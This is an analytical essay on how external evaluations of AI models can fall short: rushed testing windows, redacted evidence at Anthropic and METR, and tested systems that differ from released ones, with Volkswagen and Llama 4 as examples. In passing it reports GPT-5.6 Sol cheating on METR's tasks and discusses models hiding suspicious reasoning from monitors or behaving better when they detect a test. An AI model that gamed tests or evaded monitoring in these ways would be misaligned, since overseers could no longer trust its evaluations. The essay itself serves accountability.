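An evaluator's first attempt often understates what a model can do. With more time, the evaluator can improve the prompts, give the model better tools and find out why it failed. METR took a quicker approach with Mythos 5, running a minimal set of tests, including 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, to set an upper limit on the model's abilities. The tests did not establish a limit, and METR concluded that it would have to develop harder tasks to find one by testing alone. It thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but said a more confident assessment would need "more time, evaluations, and information from the model developer."

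Ready-made tests are also becoming less useful to the companies themselves. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, the model had roughly reached the test scores above which Anthropic could no longer easily rule out the next level of risk from automated AI research. Anthropic ruled it out mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of its employees. An outsider who arrives for three days cannot repeat that survey and has little time to build a harder test.

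Money can be as much of an obstacle as time. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request to build a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test using serious, unpublished software flaws. He said that to do this responsibly, his team would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

A short testing window also makes it hard to follow up on unexpected results. After GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tasks, one of METR's estimates of the model's time horizon excluded the affected attempts. That left no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, and the estimate was 71 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not blame a deadline for this, but an evaluator who wanted a usable figure would have to close the loopholes in the tasks and run them again.

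Apollo Research decided that it did not have enough time to do the necessary work on Claude Opus 4.6. It received one version of the model on 24 January 2026 and a second on 26 January, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo has indicated that it had less testing time than those dates suggest. According to the system card, as quoted by miclchen, Apollo expected that developing the experiments it needed would take "a significant amount of time" and "decided to not provide any formal assessment". Anthropic's own staff may also have been short of time, since the system card has a section on "evaluation integrity under time pressure".

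Apollo's decision was unusual, and I think it was more useful to readers than a hurried verdict. A weak test that finds nothing can seem reassuring, particularly in a long document full of favourable results. An evaluator in this position can protect its credibility by declining to give a verdict, but it cannot make the company wait. Apollo's decision did not delay the release, and it left the public without Apollo's judgement of the model.

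The company also needs time to fix what the evaluator finds. METR gave OpenAI preliminary results on GPT-5 six days before launch. OpenAI could have adjusted a filter in that time, but if METR had found something that required retraining, OpenAI would almost certainly have had to postpone the launch. The repaired model would then need another test. In the example above, checking that a fix had brought a fault below 0.1 per cent would take a further 15 days.

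OpenAI's work on gpt-oss shows that a less rushed review can change how a company tests its model. Outside reviewers spent several weeks examining how the company estimated the model's worst-case risks. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that the company changed its final experiments in response, and gave reasons for the recommendations it did not adopt. The article also lists OpenAI's terms for outside testers, which cover confidentiality, access and payment but do not guarantee a minimum amount of time.

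### Why companies hurry

Competition is the obvious reason for short testing. During each week of testing before launch, customers cannot buy the new model and may choose a rival's. Releases now also come so close together that their evaluations can overlap. METR published its summaries on Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 on 1 and 22 September 2026, and dated its observations on Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 23 September. If METR had spent 20 business days on each model, one at a time, the three evaluations would have taken 12 weeks.

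Companies also give safety reasons for releasing a model. OpenAI argued that GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing security flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, so broad access would let defenders repair their systems first. It warned that defenders might have less opportunity to do this as models get better at attacking. OpenAI also says it starts with strict safeguards, watches how people use the model and adjusts. It used more than 700,000 GPU-hours on automated attacks against its own safeguards for this release, and it continues these attacks after launch.

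These arguments have some force. Real users try things that no tester thought of, and delaying a model that mostly helps defenders does some harm. But learning from use works best for faults that are frequent, visible and reversible, and it is a poor way to discover that a model can help make a biological weapon. The case for launching early also doesn't justify giving outside evaluators the model late. Anthropic tested several versions of Opus 4.6 during training, including versions without safeguards, so outsiders could have tested one before the last fortnight. Evaluators who start on an early version have to repeat some work on the final one, but they can have their tests ready by then.

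Anthropic's public commitment to slow down has not obviously given evaluators more time. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as the company's first release since it called for "pacing the frontier", and names METR and Frontier Design as evaluators. METR had 10 business days for its evaluation, the same as for Mythos 5.1 before that call. One release is not enough to judge the commitment, and the company may have given METR more help in other ways.

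### When a government asks the company to wait

In June 2026 the US government also affected who could test a model and when, by asking OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners before any wider release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. Officials were then building a framework for testing new models, which they finished by August. The White House planned to show the details only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), so outsiders could not tell how long the government's tests were supposed to take.

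In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) attributes the news to Politico, which said the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. A senior US official said that the government wanted to secure American systems before the companies shared the models with partners, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

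Anthropic appeared to have complied. It had not given Mythos 5.1 to the UK institute. It announced that the model was available only to a set of US organisations while it worked with the government to widen access. METR, an American nonprofit, had 10 business days with the model. The difference in access evidently had little to do with the institute's competence or the security of its tests. As a guest evaluator, the institute could not insist on access when a company's own government objected.

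The American concern had some basis. Attackers could use a model that finds flaws in software, so a government might want to patch its own systems before anyone else sees the model. But if the testers work one after the other and the company keeps its launch date, the second tester loses whatever time the first one uses.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had already reversed the request, and that American companies could again give the institute early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) carried the report and noted that the White House and the two companies had not immediately responded to questions. The report mentioned no requirement that companies share their models.

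### Whether release is the right deadline

METR has argued since January 2025 that testing before release is an inadequate way to manage AI risk. Its main reason is the title of its post on the subject, *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. The break-in at Hugging Face was an example of this, and Apollo argues for embedded evaluators for the same reason.

METR reports that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, and it found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would not know whether its developer had made it safer or whether it had learned to avoid detection. METR considers this impossible to settle in a traditional pre-release evaluation, because the answer requires deep access to the company's internal systems. A longer testing period without that access would not be enough.

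The argument that release is the wrong deadline could help a company defend a short testing window, but only if evaluators already had access to the model during training and internal use. Otherwise, the days before release are their only chance to test it. Even with earlier access, testing just before release has a purpose, because many more people can misuse a model once it is public, and a company cannot take back weights it has published.

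METR's work on Mythos 5.2 is closer to what it recommends. METR (2026) recorded its observations on 23 September, nearly seven weeks before publishing them. It had tested an early version through ordinary remote access, with some information from Anthropic. In the November summary, METR referred readers who wanted its broader view to a separate assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. That assessment drew on much more internal information.

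## Selective disclosure: what evaluators and the public are not shown

An evaluator with deep access and plenty of time may still be unable to show readers what it found. The company decides what evidence the evaluator sees, and often what the evaluator may publish. If the company hides evidence, the evaluator may reach the wrong conclusion. Even when the evaluator sees everything and reaches the right conclusion, readers have to take it on trust if the company blocks publication of the evidence.

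A company can show evaluators material that it withholds from the public. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it is dangerous or commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them publish evidence and conclusions about the risks. Anthropic's redactions determine how much of the evidence readers see.

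### Why silence should be bad news

Economists have argued that companies will disclose almost everything without being forced to. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981. Suppose a seller knows a product's quality and can prove it at no cost. The seller can stay silent but cannot fake the proof, and buyers know all this. Quality is a number from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely.

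If quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and all sellers stay silent, buyers will assume the average, 0.5. Sellers above 0.5 then gain by proving their quality. Once they do, the average among the silent sellers is 0.25, so sellers between 0.25 and 0.5 gain by disclosing too. This continues until only the worst possible seller has no reason to disclose. Buyers only have to treat withheld evidence as unfavourable, which is called drawing an adverse inference. This practice also has a place in auditing standards.

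The argument breaks down when silence can have an innocent explanation. In a model that Ronald Dye published in 1985, some sellers have no evidence to show, and buyers cannot distinguish them from sellers who are hiding something. Suppose half of all sellers have no evidence. The others prove their quality if it is above some threshold *t* and otherwise stay silent. The silent group then contains the half without evidence, whose average quality is 0.5, and a further *t*/2 of all sellers who are hiding, whose average quality is *t*/2. Buyers who understand this value a silent seller at

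(½ × ½ + *t*/2 × *t*/2) / (½ + *t*/2) = (1 + *t*²) / (2(1 + *t*)).

A seller exactly at the threshold does equally well by speaking or staying silent, so this value must equal *t*. That gives *t*² + 2*t* − 1 = 0, and *t* = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Every seller with evidence of lower quality stays silent, and buyers treat all silent sellers as if their quality were 0.41, which greatly benefits a seller whose true quality is 0.1.

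The same steps work for any share *n* of sellers without evidence. The threshold becomes √*n* / (1 + √*n*), and the share of silent sellers who are hiding something is 1 − √*n*.

| Sellers with no evidence | Others stay silent below | Silent sellers who are hiding something |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 29% |
| 10% | 0.24 | 68% |
| 1% | 0.09 | 90% |

If a few sellers have an innocent reason to stay silent, many others can withhold evidence without being found out. When half of sellers have no evidence to disclose, a buyer who accuses every silent seller of hiding something will usually be wrong.

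In these models, buyers are perfectly rational, but real people are more trusting. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested the theory in a laboratory experiment, *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). One participant, the sender, saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and either revealed it or left the report blank. Another, the receiver, then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, while senders earned more when the receiver guessed high. Senders could not lie, and receivers knew that the sender had seen the number, so a blank report could only mean that the sender had chosen to withhold it. Senders tended to reveal high numbers and withhold low ones, yet receivers guessed too high when they saw a blank. They kept making this mistake unless they got repeated feedback about the true numbers. Readers of AI evaluations rarely get such feedback, because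 they seldom learn what a redaction concealed.

### How confidentiality gives cover

A company that builds AI models tests them constantly, so it can seldom claim to have no evidence. It can much more plausibly claim that the evidence is confidential, and that claim has the same role in Dye's model. Some material really is too sensitive to publish, and if readers cannot tell which, a company can withhold unfavourable material on the same grounds. The same arithmetic applies as long as sensitive findings are no better or worse on average than the rest. If a tenth of findings are truly confidential, the company gains by also withholding every other finding that scores below 0.24. It could then have safely published about two-thirds of what it withholds.

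The model does not estimate how AI companies behave. It assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as bad news, but people disagree about some evidence on AI. Proof that a company's research is accelerating may please its investors and alarm its regulators. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly named AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI as his first concern in September 2026, so it is not obvious that Anthropic would want to make its acceleration look small.

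Companies also sometimes volunteer bad news. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that filters meant to stop its models helping anyone build a biological weapon had been off for eleven months, until April 2026, in a large body of contractor chats. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* called this the most serious thing in the document. But disclosing one failure is weak evidence about what else a company knows, and may make readers less wary of what it has not disclosed.

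### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic's research in 2026 combined unusually wide access with heavy redaction. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up the development of better AI. If a company's models do much of its research, the company could advance too fast for outsiders or its own safety staff to keep up.

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Their effort equalled about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks, and they held about 15 interviews with Anthropic employees. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR passage listing the internal data they received, including measurements from several stages of training, the computing power used in each, test scores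 for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI.) Brinsa reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR worked from records and interviews, and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

Anthropic did withdraw one part of the plan, a check by METR of how the company divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. Anthropic dropped the check midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. Unlike the redactions, this decision kept evidence from METR as well as the public, so readers cannot rely on METR's judgement of what the check would have found.

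Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 this score had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, but stressed that this was very uncertain.

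METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. Anthropic said it had removed confidential details that might speed up its rivals. A table in the report lists the kinds of evidence METR could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, these included key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress (improvement from better methods), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

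The redacted material concerns some of the questions on which readers most need evidence. The published estimates range from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling, and METR relied partly on evidence it could not publish when it settled on about a doubling. Whether the acceleration will continue depends partly on the details of bottlenecks. Mowshowitz counts the absence of observed bottlenecks among the report's central conclusions, and regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. He also takes METR to be implying that it has a stronger case than it could publish, which may be true but which readers cannot check.

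According to METR, much of the evidence Anthropic redacted also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about it. An honest and competent evaluator could therefore have misread it, and outside scientists have no way to notice any mistake.

Anthropic's explanation is still plausible. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its policy on risk, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. According to Brinsa, McCandlish argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. Someone who thinks AI is advancing too quickly has a reason to want them kept secret, whatever Anthropic's commercial motives. METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it.

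Even with redactions, the report's scores for newer internal models made it much harder to believe that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate. Mowshowitz notes that someone who saw only public models could still argue for that view. He would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report at all. A UK committee has since asked for the full version.

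### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The access also let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with what it had written privately. In the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said AI assistance had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". News outlets repeated the claim, including Benzinga in *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

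The private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

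Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages risks from its models, has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. To meet it, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI must plausibly be the cause. A reader who saw "not yet by a factor of 2" could therefore reasonably have assumed that Anthropic was some distance from the threshold.

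In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models were low as of 15 July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold by then.

Anthropic's public wording matched its central estimate, so calling it false would be unfair, but it left out how close the estimate was to two and how unsure the company felt. Confidentiality is a weak excuse for that omission, because a competitor would hardly have learned more from "roughly two" than from "less than two". Anthropic may have had another reason, or may have summarised its own document badly. Readers waited almost twelve weeks, from 14 August to 5 November, to learn about the difference, and they learned about it only because an outsider had read both versions.

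METR's October estimate does not prove the August statement wrong. The August statement was about how much AI sped up research, while METR's figure of about 2 also includes acceleration from other causes. If AI accounted for 80 per cent of the increase, on a simple reading AI alone had raised the pace by a factor of about 1.8. The estimate also came three months after the period the August report covered.

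By early November, Anthropic had told prospective investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report, concluded from the public documents that Anthropic had already met it. Readers could draw a fairly strong conclusion from what Anthropic let METR publish, but they could not check it against the evidence METR had found most informative.

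### When the evaluator has only the company's word

Evaluators also depend on what a company tells them about things they cannot observe. METR deals with some of these by asking the company to confirm a list of assumptions that the assessment depends on, called an assurance checklist. It used one for OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025 and a similar one later that year when reviewing Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might sabotage the company's work or cause harm elsewhere.

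A chain of thought that shows no sign of a hidden plan is less reassuring if the company's training penalised the model for writing down suspicious thoughts, because the model may have learned to leave them out. An evaluator who was not present for the training has to ask the company whether it used such a penalty.

A checklist is better than an informal conversation because it commits the company to specific answers. If one turns out to be false, the company cannot easily say that the evaluator misunderstood. But an evaluator still has to trust the answers it cannot check, and the public may not see them at all. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) reproduces METR's questions but not Anthropic's answers, which METR could not publish. According to Lucas Sato of METR, METR also removed details and specific language about the checklist from its public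 GPT-5 report, along with some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, but none of the redactions affected its conclusions. The exact wording of a checklist matters because "we did not do this" is a stronger assurance than "we are not aware that we did this".

METR warned in 2025 that its review would not withstand a developer that was gaming it. A developer could do this without lying, by answering every question accurately but leaving out an important fact that nobody had asked about.

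Good follow-up questions make selective disclosure harder. In the Opus 4 review, METR asked how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors, and about a "deceptive AI persona" that had appeared in early versions of the model. It also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk report or the work behind it. METR based its follow-up questions on statements in Anthropic's checklist answers and unredacted documents. An evaluator who receives only a polished summary has less material on which to base such questions.

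The survey results in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report show how a summary can mislead without any redaction. Anthropic used a survey of its staff to help argue that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative answer. That error was minor, but METR also thought that the survey had too few participants and that its framing and questions made the results weak evidence. METR agreed that the risk was very low, mainly because of its own tests and because there were no reports that the model had automated any key field. It probably would have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone.

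The February report had no specific redactions for METR to comment on, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that the report relied substantially on evidence Anthropic had not published, including internal tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and the survey itself. Unlike a redaction, an omission does not show readers that something is missing. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out.

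Omissions can also mislead researchers who think they have the whole dataset. In 2021 Facebook acknowledged that it had left about half of its US users out of data it gave to academics, who were using the data to study how people interacted with links on the platform. Facebook had included only users whose political leanings it could detect, so the missing users were not a random half. Suppose that 30 per cent of the included users had shared a false story but only 10 per cent of the others had. The researchers would have reported 30 per cent when the true figure was 20, and analysing the data more carefully would not have corrected the error.

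Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, noticed the problem when he compared the dataset with a report Facebook had published separately. Facebook apologised and blamed a technical error. An honest mistake can do the same damage as deliberate selection, and an outsider may need a second source to detect either. Evaluators of unreleased AI models usually have no such source, because the company holds all the records.

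### Letting evaluators say what is missing

One remedy is to let evaluators tell readers what the company withheld and how much it matters, which some call meta-transparency. Anthropic tried this in 2025, when it gave METR redacted and unredacted versions of its sabotage risk report. It asked METR to comment publicly on the scope of the redactions, whether the stated reasons for them were good, how Anthropic's interests weighed against the public's, and whether any redaction was material to METR's disagreements with the report. METR found that the redactions were fairly small, that Anthropic had marked where each one occurred, and that they struck a reasonable balance. METR also asked Anthropic to summarise some redacted information about how Opus 4 differed from earlier and later models, and Anthropic added some detail.

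The terms have varied since. METR's risk report on four companies in early 2026 included one general statement that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, no redacted information from any participant was important to its conclusions. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a short review of another part of its August Risk Report. The review disclosed this right and stated that Anthropic had made no redactions. In the November assessment, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended significantly on it.

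Such statements make it harder for a company to use confidentiality to hide unfavorable findings. If an evaluator has read the withheld material and can truthfully say which parts are sensitive, readers can treat the other gaps as bad news, and the company has less to gain from creating them. Heavy redaction also becomes embarrassing when it is disclosed. Both Bot Mutiny and Brinsa put the redactions in their headlines, alongside METR's finding about acceleration. But METR did not go as far in its November statement as in its 2025 review. It said that the redactions mattered and gave Anthropic's reason for them, without judging whether they were justified.

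An evaluator's statement that no redaction affected its conclusions covers only the material the company chose to share. Some of what METR did see was difficult to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove. An evaluator also has to be willing to complain about redactions, and METR acknowledged that criticising them could affect its future access to companies.

Readers must also rely on the evaluator's judgement, which Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, distinguishes from trusting its honesty. She accepts that outside scientists will generally have to trust that an evaluator is not lying, but thinks they should be able to read the evidence and form their own view of the difficult scientific questions, because there are no settled methods yet for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. Publishing the evidence also lets other companies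 learn from it and makes it easier to tell a rigorous evaluator from an overly friendly one. She admits that redactions and limited staff make full transparency impossible, but thinks METR came fairly close in its report on the Hugging Face incident, where a careful reader's interpretation would be "about as good as mine". The November assessment fell well short of that, and METR itself wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

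A standard form could at least make the gaps easier to see. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, proposed that every evaluation report include the same six kinds of information:

- who the auditors are
- what they evaluated
- how they did it
- what access and resources they had
- how the company chose and paid them
- who reviewed the work

Reports would also have to explain their assumptions, limitations and reasons for important choices. If readers expect an entry on access and find none, they know to ask about access.

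Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on advanced AI systems from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outside organisations. Each item got 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for comprehensive information. The reports averaged 1.25 for describing what they evaluated, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for how the evaluators were chosen and paid. No report got full marks on either of the last two items, and 17 gave no information about selection and payment. Most of these reports predate METR's recent redaction statements, so current reports may disclose more than these scores suggest.

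The scores measured how fully a report described its process, so a poor process could still score well. A report that stated and justified having no independent review would get a 2 for that item. An audit card for METR's November assessment could list the eleven weeks, the 15 interviews, the cancelled check and Anthropic's right to redact. This would help readers decide how much to trust METR, but they still could not examine the evidence on bottlenecks themselves.

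## Giving the tester a different system from the one in use

A careful evaluation can still mislead readers if the company supplied a system that behaves differently from the one people use. The substitution is hard to spot because the company appears to cooperate by providing a system to test, and readers see no redactions to suggest that anything is missing. The best-documented case involves cars.

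### Volkswagen's diesel cars

A carmaker must show the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that a model meets pollution limits and get a certificate before selling it in the United States. In the standard laboratory test, the car runs on a set of rollers called a dynamometer and follows a published schedule of speeds. Using a fixed schedule makes results comparable, but it also means carmakers know exactly what the test looks like.

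In 2006 Volkswagen began designing a diesel engine to meet stricter American limits on nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* summarises what prosecutors told the court. The people involved realised that they could not design a car that met the limits and attracted enough customers, so they decided to cheat with software that recognised the published test schedules. When the software detected a test, the car ran in "dyno mode" and met the limits. Otherwise the software cut back the emission controls, and the car emitted up to 40 times the limit.

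Around 2012 some parts in Volkswagen's cars began to fail, and its engineers suspected that dyno mode was straining the exhaust system. In 2014 they made the cars start in "street mode" and switch to dyno mode only when the software detected a test. They also had the software check the angle of the steering wheel, because drivers don't steer during a test on rollers. The company added this function to cars it had already sold, through software updates that it presented as improvements to durability and emissions.

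The evidence that exposed the cars came from a small study that the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-governmental organisation, commissioned from West Virginia University to measure what European-designed diesel cars emitted on American roads. The award was about $69,000, a little over a third of the proposed budget, according to slides from the university's Center for Alternative Fuels, Engines, and Emissions (2019). For the study, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) fitted three cars with portable instruments and drove them on five Californian routes. Two of the cars also took the standard test in the laboratory of the state's regulator, the California Air Resources Board.

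| Car | Nitrogen oxides in the laboratory | Nitrogen oxides on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | About half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | A little over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW X5 | Not part of the laboratory tests | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on the hilly route |

Thompson and colleagues had checked all three cars for faults and found none. They had also driven them with warm engines, which should have lowered nitrogen oxide emissions, because these are usually higher after a cold start. But a gap between laboratory and road results does not prove cheating, as the BMW's result on hills illustrates. The researchers suggested a technical cause for part of the Jetta's emissions and limited their conclusions to the three cars.

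Volkswagen used this uncertainty to delay. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Volkswagen’s Emissions Cheating Allegations* (2015) gives the timeline. After the study came out in May 2014, the company ran its own tests and attributed the emissions to "various technical issues and unexpected in-use conditions". In December Volkswagen proposed a recalibration and recalled about 500,000 cars. California began testing the recalled cars in May 2015, found only limited improvement, widened its investigation and presented its results to Volkswagen on 8 July. According to the California regulator, the company disclosed in the meetings that followed a second calibration meant to run only during regulators' tests.

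In August 2015 the EPA and California refused to certify Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models until the company could explain the emissions. On 3 September Volkswagen admitted installing what was effectively a defeat device, the legal term for a component that weakens emission controls in normal driving without an accepted reason. According to the Justice Department, the company had been giving false explanations for more than 18 months. Volkswagen later pleaded guilty to three felonies, including obstruction of justice, and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

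The university's researchers could find the discrepancy without Volkswagen's help because the cars were on sale and the software did not recognise an ordinary drive as a test. They could not make the company explain it, but regulators could, because they could withhold a certificate that every new car needed.

The regulators also changed how they tested. A week after issuing its first notice of violation, the EPA announced that it would routinely screen cars for defeat devices. The California Air Resources Board (2015) added a new screening method to the standard test cycles and used it on Volkswagen's larger 3.0-litre diesels. In November the EPA alleged that those cars had a defeat device too. Under its settlement, Volkswagen had to test its cars on the road with the same type of portable equipment that had exposed it.

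### Llama 4 and the private variants

A milder form of the problem arose in April 2025 on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard for AI models now called Arena. Users type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns millions of votes into a score for each model. When Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone can download, it advertised a score of 1417. According to the launch text, reproduced in Willison's *Llama 4*, an "experimental chat version" earned this score.

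The version of Llama 4 on the leaderboard was not the one Meta had released. The leaderboard's operators described it as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). They published more than 2,000 of its contests. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that its answers in these contests were longer and more heavily formatted. The operators then scored the public version, and AiNews reported that it ranked below several older rivals, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

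Meta's conduct was much less serious than Volkswagen's. Meta had put "experimental" in the model's name, and the leaderboard did not expressly forbid customised versions, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out. Anyone could also download the public model and compare. Still, a reader who saw the score in an announcement of Maverick would naturally have credited it to the public model.

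A company can also test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, counted 27 private variants from Meta on the main leaderboard shortly before the Llama 4 launch, or 43 including the leaderboard for models that handle images. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard. The leaderboard operators did not require companies to release every variant they tested, and nothing guaranteed that the ranked version was the one the public could use.

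Testing many variants inflates the best score even if they are all equally good, because some will get lucky votes. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance easily explains the difference. That margin implies a standard deviation of about 10 points, so the highest of 27 identical models would on average score about 20 points too high. Nine times as many votes would cut that bias to about 7 points.

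How much companies gained in practice is disputed. Singh and colleagues report in one passage that their simulation produced a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, and in another about 50 points from 20. These figures are hard to reconcile. Arena objects in *Our response* that the size of the simulated gain depends on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ. Its own estimate is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive. Arena also argues that helping companies find their best model is a good thing. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since Arena runs the leaderboard and many of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which competes on it.

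Arena is probably right that new votes remove the luck. They do not remove an advantage that comes from tailoring a model to voters' tastes, and they help only if people vote on the version the company released. If a company wants a score at launch for a model it has not yet fully released, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* now requires it to confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. Arena removes the model if it finds that they differ, and treats pre-release scores as preliminary until it has enough new votes. Companies can still test several variants, and Arena relies on their written confirmation until someone notices a difference.

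### Early checkpoints and ordinary drift

Evaluators of dangerous capabilities often test a version of the model that the company never releases, and they usually know this. METR evaluated an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, the UK AI Security Institute received an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and SecureBio tested two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5. miclchen, who lists these cases, warns that these checkpoints could differ meaningfully from the released models.

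The companies disclosed these differences, and evaluators often have good reasons to ask for an early version or one without safeguards. But they need to know how the tested version relates to the released one. If a company trains a model further after the test, a statement such as "we changed only its tone" is a safety claim that somebody has to check.

Companies also adjust the model, its instructions and its filters after release, and customers find new uses for it. Brundage and colleagues expect that these changes can make parts of an audit misleading within days or weeks. They suggest that every finding should state the conditions it depends on and expire automatically when one of them stops being true. Even an unchanged model can perform worse if people start using it differently, which is one reason Vadlamani and colleagues want auditors to keep monitoring systems after release.

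Drift changes a system's answers over time for evaluators and customers alike, and may make them better or worse, whereas deliberate substitution gives the two groups different treatment on the same day, in the company's favour. Volkswagen's cars passed in the laboratory and failed on the road during the same period, so age or a later software change could not explain the gap.

Same-day differences can also have innocent causes. A company may be trying out an update on some of its customers, or may have switched off a filter at the evaluator's request. A model may also behave better because it has detected a test, even if no one at the company intended it to. To tell these explanations apart, an evaluator needs the company's records of which version and settings each user received.

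A manufacturer applying to certify a car in the United States must list every device that adjusts the emission controls in response to conditions such as speed or temperature, and must explain why it is not a defeat device. Regulators who find an unlisted device can object to the omission without first proving why the company installed it. An AI company could give evaluators a similar list of every condition under which its product uses a different model, filter or set of instructions.

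### What black-box testing can rule out

A company that knows which account belongs to the evaluator can give that account a safe model and give its customers a dangerous one. The evaluator would receive the same answers from a company that gave everybody the safe model, so no analysis of those answers can tell the two companies apart, and sending more prompts through the same account will not help.

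The experiment by Goyal and colleagues, in which a developer swapped its model's outputs, fits this argument. Extra queries did not help an auditor who saw only final predictions. Access to the model's internals did help, but the result would still have been a poor basis for accusing a company of cheating.

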